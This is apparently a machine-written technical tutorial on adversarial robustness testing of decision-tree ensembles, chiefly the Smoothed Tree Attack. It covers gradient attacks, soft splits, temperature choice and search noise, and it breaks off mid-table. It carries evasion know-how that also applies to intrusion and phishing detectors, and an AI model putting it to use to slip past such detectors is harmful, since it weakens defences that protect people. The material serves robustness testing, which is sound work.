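# Adversarial attacks on non-differentiable models through a smoothed surrogate

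## Models without gradients and what an adversarial test asks of them

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier's prediction becomes wrong. Adversarial robustness testing is the search for such inputs before the model goes into use. Researchers developed most of its tools for neural networks, whose outputs vary gradually with the input, so testers can use calculus to find which small change does the most harm. The output of a decision tree, or of a forest or boosted ensemble built from trees, stays constant over whole regions of inputs and then jumps. Some neural networks with internal hard thresholds behave the same way.

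One remedy is to build a differentiable approximation of the target model, called a smoothed surrogate, then search the surrogate with gradients and test every candidate found on the target model. For trees, the central case is the Smoothed Tree Attack (STA), which Castiglione, Ding and colleagues at the research company Borealis AI proposed in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022). STA softens every split of a tree ensemble and then runs a gradient search on the result.

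### The test as a formula

Castiglione and colleagues write the test in a general form. Given a model M and an input x, the tester looks for an x′ such that

Ψ(M(x′), M(x)) > δ while Φ(x′, x) ≤ ε.

Here Φ measures how far the input has moved and Ψ how far the prediction has moved. δ is the largest shift in prediction the tester accepts, and ε is the tolerance, the largest change to the input that the test allows. For a classifier, the condition on the prediction is M(x′) ≠ M(x), and if the model classified x correctly, a changed label is a wrong label. A tester repeats the search over many inputs and reports the accuracy under attack, which is the share of inputs the model still classifies correctly and is lower for stronger attacks.

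The distance Φ requires a norm, a rule for combining the changes in many features into one number. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) use four norms in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. The choice of norm determines what kind of adversarial example a search tends to find.

| Norm | What it computes | Value for the change (0.3, 0, −0.4) | Changes it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
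| L0 | number of features changed | 2 | few features, by any amount |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | few features, by modest amounts |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 0.5 | small changes, less concentrated |
| L∞ | largest single change | 0.4 | many features, each as little as possible |

Most gradient attacks use the L∞ norm, so the allowed inputs form a box around x in which each feature can move independently by up to ε in either direction.

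A tolerance means little unless its scale is given, because features can have very different ranges. Pixels all share one range, but a table of customers may hold ages next to incomes. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a study of network intrusion detectors, Zaro (2026) converts the tolerance back into raw units. On log-scaled, standardised traffic features, ε = 0.2 lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature, and ε = 0.5 lets them multiply it by about five. For trees, a convenient unit is σ_j, the standard deviation of feature j in the training data.

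### How gradient attacks climb

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss J(x, y), a number that is large when the network's prediction for x is far from the true label y. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes x to increase J. To choose the changes, it uses the gradient ∇ₓJ, which lists how fast the loss rises as each feature of x increases.

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

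x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The formula comes from treating J as linear near x. A change η then raises the loss by η · ∇ₓJ, and under an L∞ limit the best η moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that increases J. The attack needs one gradient and one step. It works because small contributions add up. In a linear model with n weights of average size m, the output shifts by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of features even though no feature moves by more than ε. On images of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to 0.25 and raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger "maxout" network to 89.4%.

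Real loss surfaces curve, so a single long step can overshoot. The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, takes many short steps of size α instead, recomputes the gradient at each, and clips every feature back into the permitted box:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = Clip( x⁽ⁱ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ⁱ⁾, y)) ).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same loop, but it replaces clipping with projection onto the set of inputs the test allows, and in practice testers start it from several random points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that PGD reaches about as high a loss as any method that relies on gradients alone, though they granted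 that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist.

All of these attacks assume that the tester can read the whole model and that the model has a useful gradient. The tester can read the whole of a tree, but it has no useful gradient.

### A tree with one split

A decision tree sends an input through a series of comparisons of the form x_j > v, where v is a fixed threshold, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the output. The running example is a tree with one feature and one split, which outputs 1 if x > 5 and 0 otherwise. The input is x = 4, its true label is 0, and the feature spread is 2.

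The slope at 4 is the limit of [f(4 + h) − f(4)] / h as h shrinks. For any h smaller than 1 in size, both outputs are 0, so the quotient is 0 and so is the gradient. The gradient is also 0 at every other point except x = 5, where a step to the right gives a quotient of 1/h. This grows without bound as h shrinks, so no gradient exists there. The loss depends on x only through the output, so it is flat wherever the output is flat.

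FGSM now computes sign(0) = 0 and returns x = 4. BIM also returns 4, after any number of steps. Both miss the adversarial example x′ = 5.1, which is only 1.1 away, a little over half a feature spread. That is well within a tolerance of 1.5, and they would still miss it with a tolerance of 100.

Random starts help PGD only by luck. A uniform draw from the permitted interval, 2.5 to 5.5, lands above 5 one time in six. If a misclassification required ten features to cross such a threshold at once, independent draws would succeed about once in 60 million tries, and the gradient would not improve any of them.

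A plateau is a region where the output does not change. With several features it is a box, because each comparison on the way to a leaf cuts off one side of one feature's range. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) describes every leaf by its "bounding box", for example all inputs with 3 < x₁ ≤ 7 and x₂ ≤ 2. The output can jump at the boundaries of the box.

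Any hard threshold produces this property, so models other than trees can have it too. Goodfellow and colleagues encountered it in their own method, FGSM, which uses the sign function. That function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so training a network by gradient descent could not account for how FGSM's perturbations would change with the network's parameters.

### Many trees, smaller steps

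People rarely deploy a single tree. They combine many, and Castiglione and colleagues cover the common designs with one formula, a weighted sum over trees D₁, D₂, and so on:

M(x) = Σₜ wₜ Dₜ(x).

When the trees give class labels, each tree casts a vote of weight wₜ, and the model predicts the label with the largest total. A random forest trains each tree on its own random sample of the data and averages their outputs. Boosting adds trees in sequence, training each to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost, a widely used package for boosted trees, follows the same formula.

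A sum of step functions is still a step function, so an ensemble of trees is one too. Each of its plateaus is the overlap of one leaf box from every tree, so adding trees makes the plateaus smaller and usually makes the jumps between them smaller. The forests in the STA experiments had 100 trees of depth at most 4. That allows up to 16 leaves per tree and up to 16¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, though only combinations whose boxes overlap correspond to any input. The resulting surface can look smooth at a large scale, but its gradient is still zero inside every plateau, just as it is for the tree with one split.

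A model without gradients can still have adversarial examples, though an attacker can't find them by following the model's gradient. Kantchelian and colleagues computed the smallest change to an input that would cause a misclassification for a range of models on a digit recognition task, including linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a three-layer neural network. Boosted trees and random forests had competitive accuracy but were the most brittle of the models tested.

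### Access, and three ways past the plateau

How a tester gets around the plateaus depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, the tester can read the model's structure and parameters, such as the number 5 in the running example. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read answers. Each such exchange is one query, and the answers come in two kinds.

With score access, the model returns a probability or a margin for each class. In a forest of 100 voting trees, one tree switching its vote may lower a score from 0.62 to 0.61 long before the label flips, so the tester can measure the search's progress. Bare labels don't show these small changes, so the search has to start from an input the model already gets wrong and work back towards x. If a tester knows that the one-split tree returns 1 at x = 8 and 0 at x = 4, trying 6, then 5, then 5.5 halves the interval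 containing the threshold each time.

Smoothing from inside, as STA does, replaces every hard comparison with a gradual one whose softness depends on a temperature τ. It needs white-box access, because softening a split requires knowing its feature and threshold. Smoothing from outside leaves the model unchanged and averages its outputs over many noisy copies of the input, so it needs only queries. The tester can also search the discrete structure directly, without using gradients. Zhang and colleagues start from any misclassified input and move towards x by changing one tree's leaf at a time, which also requires access to the model's internals.

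Some testers generate adversarial examples on a separate model instead of a smoothed surrogate. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports running FGSM and PGD on a convolutional neural network and then giving the altered inputs to a random forest, without using any information from the forest. Adversarial examples often carry over between models, but this network is not a smoothed surrogate in the sense used here, because nothing ties its slopes to the forest's thresholds. A poor result may therefore reflect only a poor match between the two models. A true surrogate also has an approximation gap, a difference between its output and the target model's, so every adversarial example found on it has to be checked on the target model.

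### A failed search and a proof

For each input there is a true smallest change that flips the prediction. Zhang and colleagues write it as

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where δ now stands for the change to the input. In the running example r* is 1, or strictly a hair more, since the split needs x to exceed 5. An attack that turns up x′ = 6 has proved that r* is at most 2. Every success gives an upper bound of this kind. Proving robustness needs a lower bound, a demonstration that no point within ε changes the prediction, and a search that comes back empty supplies no such thing. As Mądry and colleagues put it, one can never be certain that a given attack finds the worst example.

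In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) show how a failed attack can make a model look robust. They attacked an XGBoost model that detects phishing web addresses and measured its average accuracy over tolerances from 0 to 0.30 feature spreads. The model scored 0.981 without an attack and averaged 0.980 under ZOO, which estimates slopes by querying the model at two nearby points. Under Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, the average was 0.362. ZOO failed because two nearby points usually share a leaf box, so the difference between their outputs is zero. In a separate check, increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 did not change its result. HopSkipJump lowered the average to 0.653, even though it uses only labels and so has less information than ZOO.

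These are single runs on a few hundred inputs, and the attacks had different numbers of queries, so any ranking of the attacks is less reliable. The finding that the model is fragile is unaffected, because an input that fools the model does so no matter how many queries it took to find.

Zaro found the opposite on different data. The performance of a random forest and an XGBoost model for intrusion detection barely changed under either a score-based query search or a search that read the trees' thresholds and tried values on either side of them. The searches alone could not rule out a repeat of the phishing result, so Zaro then ran an exact solver, which either finds an evasion inside the permitted box or shows that none exists. At ε = 0.2, it certified detection of at least 99.8% of attack flows for the forest and 100.0%, to one decimal place, for XGBoost. Across all runs, including those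 at ε = 0.5, the solver found 55 genuine evasions and left 49 flows undecided. Some flows were undecided because time ran out, and others because the solver's answer failed to fool the real model, so evasions found by an exact method still need to be checked on the target.

The certificate covers only the box that Zaro defined, in which the attacker could alter 42 of the 82 features. Zaro suspects, but has not tested, that many of the trees' splits use the other 40. Rajhans and Khawarev let their attacks change every feature, which may explain part of the contrast.

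An exact method that runs to completion determines whether an adversarial example exists, and can also find the smallest change that produces one. But Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for tree ensembles, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Castiglione and colleagues consider exact methods impractical for a job with hundreds of trees, thousands of features and millions of inputs to test. Their smoothed attack is faster but cannot certify that a model is robust. They acknowledge that it may miss weaknesses, and that wrongly declaring a model robust can itself do harm.

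## Turning hard splits into soft ones, and how soft to make them

STA keeps a tree's features, thresholds and leaf values and changes only what happens at a split. The original tree sends an input down one branch, while the smoothed tree sends it down both, in proportions that depend on how far the input lies from the threshold. Those proportions change gradually as the input changes, which gives a gradient search a usable gradient. The tester chooses how gradually they change, and a bad choice can make a fragile model look robust.

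### From one split to a whole ensemble

Where the tree has the comparison x_j > v, Castiglione and colleagues put

q(x) = sigmoid( (x_j − v) / (τσ_j) ), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at z = 0. The value q is the share of the input that takes the "greater than" branch, and 1 − q takes the other. An input exactly on the threshold divides evenly between the branches, while one far above it goes almost entirely to the "greater than" branch, as in the original tree. The temperature τ sets how far above the threshold an input must be for this to happen. As τ approaches zero, the curve becomes a vertical step and reproduces the original split.

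Dividing by the feature spread σ_j puts all splits on one scale. Suppose a credit model splits income at 30,000 and age at 40, with spreads of 15,000 and 12. An applicant who earns 29,000 and is 39.2 years old is 0.067 spreads below both thresholds, so q is the same at both splits. Without the division, x_j − v would be −1,000 at one split and −0.8 at the other, and no single value of τ could soften both sensibly. The spread is still a crude scale for a skewed feature, such as investment income that is zero for most people and very large for a few. The few large values inflate the spread, so a given τ blurs together the thresholds that separate everyone else.

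Most leaves lie behind several splits, and a leaf's share is the product of the shares along its path. Take a tree that first compares x with 3 and then, for inputs above 3, compares x with 5. Call the two soft splits q₃ and q₅. The leaf for x ≤ 3 receives 1 − q₃, the leaf between the thresholds receives q₃(1 − q₅), and the leaf above 5 receives q₃q₅. These add up to 1. The smoothed tree's output is the average of its leaf values, weighted by the shares, and the ensemble's output is the usual weighted sum over trees:

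M̃(x) = Σₜ wₜ Σₚ aₚ Πₗ Qₗ(x).

Here p runs over the paths of tree t, aₚ is the value at the leaf where path p ends, and l runs over the splits on that path. Qₗ is q or 1 − q, depending on which branch the path takes. For a classifier, aₚ has to be a list with one vote per class, since nobody can multiply the label "refuse" by 0.3. (Readers who go back to the paper will find the left-hand subtree in both terms of its formula for a single softened node. This is a misprint, and the formula for whole paths is correct.)

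The surrogate needs no training and no data beyond the feature spreads, but it takes more computation to evaluate than the target model. A hard tree of depth 4 makes at most four comparisons per input. In the smoothed tree, every leaf receives a share of the input, so evaluating it takes up to 15 sigmoids. For a forest of 100 such trees, that is up to 1,500 sigmoids instead of at most 400 comparisons. Sampling one path per tree, which a later section covers, avoids most of this extra computation.

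### Soft trees before STA

Soft splits are older than adversarial testing. *Soft Decision Trees* (İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın, 2012) uses the same sigmoid and the same products along paths to improve predictions, and cites an earlier relative, the hierarchical mixture of experts of Jordan and Jacobs. A soft tree interpolates between neighbouring leaves, so it can fit a smooth curve with fewer of them. On noisy samples from a sine wave, a soft tree with seven nodes was about as accurate as a hard one with 37. On ten regression datasets, the soft trees were always smaller, and on six of them they also had significantly lower error. On ten classification datasets, they did better than hard trees on three, worse on two and tied on five.

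Those trees are soft from the start. Gradient descent adjusts both the leaf values and the splits, each of which can weigh all the features at once, and the soft output is the model's actual prediction. Random starting values worked poorly, so İrsoy and colleagues begin each new node from the best hard split, give it a finite slope and copy its leaf values. The result is nearly identical to an STA node. Training then changes the node, whereas STA has to leave it as it is, because a surrogate with different thresholds would no longer match the model under test. Castiglione and colleagues say the fundamental difference is that they smooth a finished ensemble in order to test it.

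They do not cite *FOCUS* (Lucic, Haned and colleagues, 2019), which had already softened trained trees to produce counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, such as the extra income that would have turned a refused loan into an approved one. For an adversarial example, the new prediction must also be wrong.

FOCUS scales every feature to the range from 0 to 1 and gives all splits the same steepness, which plays the role of 1/(τσ_j). It also softens the final choice between classes. Lucic and colleagues use the letter τ for that second setting, and a larger value makes the choice harder, so their τ runs in the opposite direction from STA's. To explain a prediction y for an input x, they look for an altered input x̄ that minimises

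1[target model still predicts y at x̄] · M̃(y | x̄) + β · d(x, x̄).

The bracket equals 1 until the target model's prediction changes and 0 afterwards. M̃(y | x̄) is the surrogate's probability for the old label, d is a distance, and β is the weight on that distance. Success therefore depends only on the target model, while the surrogate supplies a direction for changing x̄. Once the prediction has changed, only the distance term remains, and minimising it moves x̄ back towards x. In Lucic and colleagues' plots, the average distance rises until every input has a counterfactual and then starts to fall.

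FOCUS found a valid counterfactual for every test input in all 42 combinations of dataset, model and distance tested. Of these, 36 included a comparison with Feature Tweaking, which moves the input just far enough to reach a differently labelled leaf in one tree. The FOCUS examples were closer to the original input on average in 20 settings and further away in eight, with no significant difference in the rest. Feature Tweaking did best on single decision trees, which makes sense because the nearest leaf with another label gives the closest counterfactual, and smoothing can't improve on it. In a forest, changing one tree's vote often doesn't change the majority.

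Lucic and colleagues also measured how often the surrogate and the target model gave the same label on unaltered inputs. Agreement ranged from 0.70, for a random forest that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, to 0.954, for a random forest that predicts loan defaults. They regard 0.70 as reasonable, though a surrogate that disagrees with the model on three inputs in ten would be a poor replacement for it. The search still succeeded on every input, so a gradient search can apparently work despite considerable disagreement, as long as the surrogate's gradients point in the right direction.

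### How steep the slope is at each temperature

In the running example, the split is at 5, the input is x = 4 and the feature spread σ_j is 2. The smoothed tree's output is q = sigmoid((x − 5)/(2τ)). The derivative of sigmoid(z) is sigmoid(z) · (1 − sigmoid(z)), so the slope of the output with respect to x is q(1 − q)/(τσ_j).

| Temperature τ | Surrogate's output at x = 4 | Slope at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
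| 1 | 0.378 | 0.118 |
| 0.32 | 0.173 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.033 |
| 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |

At τ = 1 the gradient clearly points right, towards the adversarial examples above 5. At τ = 0.01 it still points right, but STA adds the gradient itself to the input, and adding 10⁻²⁰ to 4 changes nothing. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign, such as FGSM, could in principle still use a gradient this small. But even that attack gets no direction once the input is more than about 17τ spreads above the split, because q then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and q(1 − q) is exactly 0.

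The steepest slope comes at an intermediate temperature, and a short calculation shows which one. Let d be the distance from the input to the split, in units of σ_j, and let z = d/τ. The size of the slope is then

(1 / (dσ_j)) · z / (4 cosh²(z/2)).

For a given split, d and σ_j are fixed, so only the part with z matters. Its derivative is zero when z · tanh(z/2) = 1, which gives z ≈ 1.54. The best temperature is therefore τ ≈ 0.65d, or about 0.32 in the running example, where d = 0.5.

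An ensemble has hundreds of splits at different distances from the input, so no single temperature suits them all. A split 0.1 spreads away has its steepest slope at τ = 0.065, and one 2 spreads away has it at τ = 1.3. Setting the temperature too low reduces the slope far more than setting it too high. A temperature ten times too high for a split still leaves 17% of its steepest possible slope, while one ten times too low leaves about one part in 70,000.

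Long paths make low temperatures worse. Suppose that, in the earlier case where an adversarial example requires ten features to cross a threshold at once, all ten splits lie on one path, each with the same distance and spread as in the running example. The slope for each feature is the slope at its own split times the shares at the other nine. At τ = 1 that is 0.118 × 0.378⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. This slope is small but equal for all ten features and has the right sign for each, so a search that scales its steps up can use it. At τ = 0.1 the slope is about 9 × 10⁻²². İrsoy and colleagues found the same effect in training, where updates shrink as a tree grows deeper, and adapted the step size to compensate.

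The slope fades this fast because the sigmoid's tails are exponential. Other curves have longer tails. *GRANDE* (2023), a method that trains tree ensembles by gradient descent, uses a scaled softsign, ½(1 + z/(1 + |z|)), whose slope falls only as the inverse square of the distance. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) makes the same choice, on the grounds that the alternatives can handle inputs far from a threshold badly. In the running example at τ = 0.01, the softsign's slope is 0.0096, while the sigmoid's is 10⁻²⁰. But the softsign leaks about 1% of the input into the wrong branch, against practically none with the sigmoid, and a path with four such splits loses about 4% of its share. Both works concern training, so whether a softsign would make an attack stronger is an open question.

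### What smoothing distorts

A high τ gives the tester a useful slope, but it also widens the approximation gap, M̃(x) − M(x). At x = 4 the one-split tree outputs 0, so the middle column of the table above is also the gap, which is 0.378 at τ = 1 and 0.0067 at τ = 0.1. With one split the gap never changes the label, because q exceeds ½ exactly when x exceeds 5, whatever the temperature, but when splits combine the surrogate's label can be wrong.

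For the earlier tree with splits at 3 and 5, setting x = 4 and τσ_j = 1 gives q₃ = sigmoid(1) = 0.731 and q₅ = sigmoid(−1) = 0.269. Multiplying along the paths gives the leaf shares in the first row below. The lowest leaf receives a larger share than the highest, even though 4 is halfway between the thresholds.

| How the noise enters | Leaf x ≤ 3 | Leaf 3 < x ≤ 5 | Leaf x > 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
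| Fresh noise at each split (STA) | 0.269 | 0.534 | 0.197 |
| One noise value for both splits | 0.269 | 0.462 | 0.269 |

A soft split is equivalent to a hard split with a noisy input. Suppose we add random noise to x from the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. If the noise has scale τσ_j, the probability that the noisy x exceeds v is exactly sigmoid((x − v)/(τσ_j)). Multiplying the shares is correct only if each split receives fresh noise.

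If both splits share one noise value, every draw that puts x above 5 also puts it above 3, so the top leaf receives the full 0.269. If each split draws fresh noise, x can fall below 3 at the first split even when the second split's noise would put it above 5. This happens with probability 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.072, so the top leaf's share is lower by that amount and the middle leaf's is higher by the same amount. The lowest leaf's share is the same in both rows because it depends on only one comparison.

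Smoothing also makes the order of the splits matter. A tree that compares x with 5 first and with 3 second makes the same prediction for every input, but its smoothed shares are 0.197, 0.534 and 0.269. STA can therefore give different surrogates for two trees that make identical predictions.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, avoid the contradiction. They work with ensembles of one-split trees and, to certify robustness, calculate the exact distribution of the ensemble's output when the input is noisy. They merge all the splits on a feature and find the probability that one noisy value falls between each pair of neighbouring thresholds. They then combine the features, whose noise is independent. By the same reasoning, STA's product is exact for any path whose splits all use different features.

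An attack can work without exact smoothing, and in this example the exact version, which uses shared noise, is further from the target model. Suppose the middle leaf has the value 1 and the outer leaves 0. At x = 4, the hard tree outputs 1. STA's surrogate outputs 0.534, which rounds to the right label, while the shared-noise version outputs 0.462, which does not. The difference matters in practice when an attack averages a black-box model's answers over noisy inputs. That average uses one noise value per feature for the whole model, so it can give a search a different surface from the one produced by softening the splits inside the tree.

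The same example shows how an adversarial input can work on the surrogate and fail on the target. At τσ_j = 1, STA's surrogate outputs more than ½ only between 3.42 and 4.58, while the target model predicts 1 from 3 to 5. A search that starts at 4 and stops when the surrogate's label changes will move about 0.58, but changing the target's label requires a move of at least 1. When τσ_j is above about 1.13, the surrogate's output never reaches ½, so the middle region disappears. At τσ_j = 0.2, the surrogate's boundaries are within 0.0001 of the true ones.

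### The temperature experiment

Castiglione and colleagues tested temperatures between 0.001 and 1 on three public datasets. The task in German Credit is to classify loan applicants as good or bad risks, in Adult to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and in Breast Cancer to tell malignant tumours from benign ones.

| Dataset | Best τ | Approximate range of accuracy under attack across temperatures |
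|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.052 | 40–65% |
| Adult | 0.105 | 0–40% |
| Breast Cancer | 0.026 | 10–40% |

These ranges are rough because they are read from the axes of plots, but the effect is large. On Adult, a tester who chose the temperature badly might report about 40% accuracy under attack, when a better choice would have brought accuracy close to zero.

At τ = 0.001 the attack was usually weaker than at τ = 0.1. Castiglione and colleagues attribute this to saturated sigmoids, which is consistent with the running example. At τ = 0.001, the sigmoid for a split only 0.05 spreads away is as saturated as the one in the example at τ = 0.01, where the slope was too small to move the input. At τ = 1 the search did move the input, but the attack did poorly on German Credit because the inputs that fooled the surrogate no longer fooled the target model.

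If only the slope mattered, the best τ would be 0.65 times the distance to the split, and the three optima would correspond to splits about 0.08, 0.16 and 0.04 spreads away. Distances that small are plausible in an ensemble with over a thousand splits, where some threshold lies close to almost any input. This estimate is rough because the best τ also depends on the approximation gap. Three datasets are too few to establish a default, and their optima differ by a factor of four, but all three lie between 0.02 and 0.11, which is a reasonable range to try first.

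For the main STA results, Castiglione and colleagues chose τ from a grid that they write as 10e−3, 10e−2, 10e−1 and 1. Taken literally, this is 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 1, but they probably meant 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Either grid has a value very close to the optimum for Adult, but the nearest values for German Credit and Breast Cancer are off by factors of about 1.9 and 2.6. A finer grid might have produced somewhat stronger attacks on those two datasets.

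### Choosing τ and paying for it

Researchers who train trees by gradient descent face the same trade-off. *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?* (2024) describes finding the right scale for the sigmoid as an unsolved difficulty and sharpens the curve in stages instead. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, start training at a temperature of 1, lower it by a constant factor at each stage, and replace the soft splits with hard ones at the end. A tester can also shrink the smoothing during a search, but the simplest approach is to pick one temperature by trial:

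1. Set aside some inputs that the target model classifies correctly and that will play no part in the reported result.
2. Choose candidate temperatures at roughly equal ratios, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With white-box access, the distances from these inputs to nearby thresholds, multiplied by 0.65, show whether the range is sensible.
3. Run the complete attack at each temperature, with the tolerance and number of steps planned for the real test.
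4. Run the target model on every input the attack returns and record the accuracy under attack. Record as well how many of those inputs changed the surrogate's label.
5. Keep the temperature with the lowest accuracy under attack. If it sits at the end of the range, extend the range, and if time allows, try finer values around it.

The two numbers from step 4 help diagnose a weak attack. If the attack changes even the surrogate's label for only a few inputs, the temperature is probably too low and the search is hardly moving. If it changes the surrogate's label for many inputs but not the target's, the temperature is too high.

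Each temperature has to be scored on the target model. Scoring on the surrogate would favour high temperatures, at which labels change too easily, as they did at 3.42 in the two-split tree. Choosing by agreement between surrogate and target would favour temperatures near τ = 0, where agreement is almost perfect but the search can't move.

Lucic and colleagues tuned FOCUS in much this way. They looked for settings that gave every input a valid counterfactual on the original model, and among those they preferred the smallest average distance. For one boosted ensemble on the loan data, the tuned surrogates agreed with the target on 94%, 74% or 91% of inputs, depending on which distance they were minimising. The best softness seems to depend on the distance as well as on the model and the data, so a tester who changes any of these should tune again.

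Tuning the temperature on separate inputs saves computation and keeps comparisons between attacks fair, but the adversarial examples are valid without it. A tester with enough time can try several temperatures on every test input and count the input as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Trying more temperatures can lower the accuracy under attack but never raise it, so any attack used for comparison should get a similar number of attempts.

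If the tester tries G temperatures on a held-out set that is a fraction h of the size of the test set, the search and final attack together take 1 + Gh times as long as a single attack on the test set. With four temperatures and a held-out set as large as the test set, they take five times as long. For random forests at ε = 0.2, Castiglione and colleagues report that the full STA search took 0.32 seconds on German Credit and 3.21 seconds on Adult. NES, a black-box attack that estimates slopes from random queries, took 1.56 and 4.17 seconds on the same datasets.

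The STA times appear to leave out tuning. If so, the tuned attack would take about 1.6 seconds on German Credit, no faster than NES, and about 16 seconds on Adult, nearly four times slower than NES, although NES also has settings to choose. Tuning on a held-out set one tenth the size of the test set would reduce the STA times to about 0.45 and 4.5 seconds.

But a small held-out set gives noisy scores. German Credit has 1,000 rows, and Castiglione and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation, so each test set has about 333. A tenth of that is 33 inputs, and an accuracy of 45% measured on so few has a standard error of nearly 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a useless temperature, but probably not to choose between 0.05 and 0.1.

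## Searching the smoothed trees: steps, noise and limits on each feature

Once the splits are soft, the search itself differs little from BIM. Castiglione and colleagues give formulas for a single update, but no complete listing, number of steps or noise level. With those gaps filled in the usual way, the attack on one input x runs as follows:

1. Start the running point at x, and work out from x the range within which each feature may move.
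2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the running point.
3. Add noise to one randomly chosen feature, then add the gradient to the whole point.
4. Pull any feature that has left its range back to the nearer end.
5. Copy the point and turn the copy into a record that could exist, for example by rounding 2.4 children to 2.
6. Run the target model on the copy. If the label is wrong and the copy is closer to x than any earlier success, store it.
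7. Repeat from step 2 until the steps run out. Return the stored copy, or count the input as one that survived.

Step 5 is not part of STA, and its absence matters for tables of customers or network connections.

The search should continue after the surrogate's label changes, because the target's label may not change until the point has moved further, as in the earlier tree with splits at 3 and 5. Testing every candidate on the target adds little computation, since the hard trees take much less to run than the smoothed ones. Frequent tests also catch cases where the running point fools the target at one step but no longer does at a later one.

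A tester who only wants to measure accuracy under attack can stop at the first successful adversarial input. To find out how small a successful change can be, the tester can continue the search or repeatedly halve the interval between that input and x, as in the earlier search that used only labels.

### Steps in raw units

Without noise, STA's printed update is

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ⁱ⁾ + ∇ₓJ(M̃, x⁽ⁱ⁾, y).

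BIM uses only the gradient's sign and a step size α, but STA adds the unmodified gradient, which causes problems when features have different scales.

The applicant from the last section earns 29,000 and is 39.2 years old, with splits at 30,000 and 40 and spreads of 15,000 and 12. To keep the arithmetic simple, each split here has its own one-split tree, and the loss is the sum of the two outputs. Both splits have the same q, but the slope is also divided by σ_j, so at τ = 0.1 it is 0.19 per year of age and 0.00015 per unit of income. The update adds exactly those amounts. Age passes 40 on the fifth step, while income would need about six million steps to pass 30,000. Measured in spreads, age moves about 1.6 million times as fast as income, because the ratio of the two spreads affects both the slope and the conversion of distance into spreads.

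Taking the sign removes only one of those two factors. Age and income would then both move by α, but income would still have 1,000 units to cover and age 0.8. The step also has to grow with the feature's scale, as it does in the method of Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, an attack on neural networks that classify tabular data. Their update is

x_j ← x_j + α · R_j · sign(g_j),

where g_j is the gradient for feature j and R_j is the width of that feature's range. They set the tolerance to 1/30 of the range, α to a hundredth of the tolerance, and the number of steps to 100. All the steps together therefore cover one tolerance, which is half the width of the permitted box.

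For STA, the simplest fix is to divide every feature by its spread before the search starts, so that the two features move the same number of spreads per step. Testers who standardised the data before training the trees have already done this. Castiglione and colleagues do not say whether they did, and they stress that data for tree models often lack such scaling. Their limit on each feature accounts for scale, but it only restricts how far the feature may move, and its speed still depends on the raw gradient.

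### Noise for a search that stalls

Even with well-scaled steps, the search can stall wherever a low temperature leaves almost no slope. Castiglione and colleagues also note that the steepest direction may not lead to the nearest adversarial example, which may lie in the opposite direction, beyond a small hill.

Their remedy is to add noise at every step:

x⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ = (1 ± ξ) x⁽ⁱ⁾ + ∇ₓJ(M̃, x⁽ⁱ⁾, y).

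At each step they pick one feature j at random, draw ξ_j from a normal distribution with mean 0 and noise level λ, and set ξ to 0 for all other features. The ± has no effect because this distribution is symmetric about 0. They argue that multiplying keeps the noise in proportion to the feature. If ξ has a standard deviation of 5%, one draw in four carries the applicant's income past 30,000 and one in three carries the age past 40, both large improvements on six million steps.

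However, STA's noise is proportional to the feature's value, so a value of zero stays at zero, since (1 ± ξ) · 0 = 0 for every ξ. Tabular data contain many zeros. One-hot encoding, for example, uses one column per category, with 1 in the column that applies and 0 in all the others. STA's noise can change the 1 to 0.95 or 1.05, but it always leaves the other columns at 0.

The gradient can in principle move a value away from zero, but it may be too weak. Suppose 10% of people belong to a category, which gives its column a spread of 0.3, and a tree splits the column at 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the slope at 0 is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. A hundred steps raise the value from 0 to only 0.0002, which the noise then multiplies.

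Other kinds of randomness do not have this defect. The table compares their sizes for the same applicant. The noise rows show one standard deviation, and the last row shows the largest possible move.

| Source of randomness | Income of 29,000 | Age of 39.2 | One-hot column at 0 |
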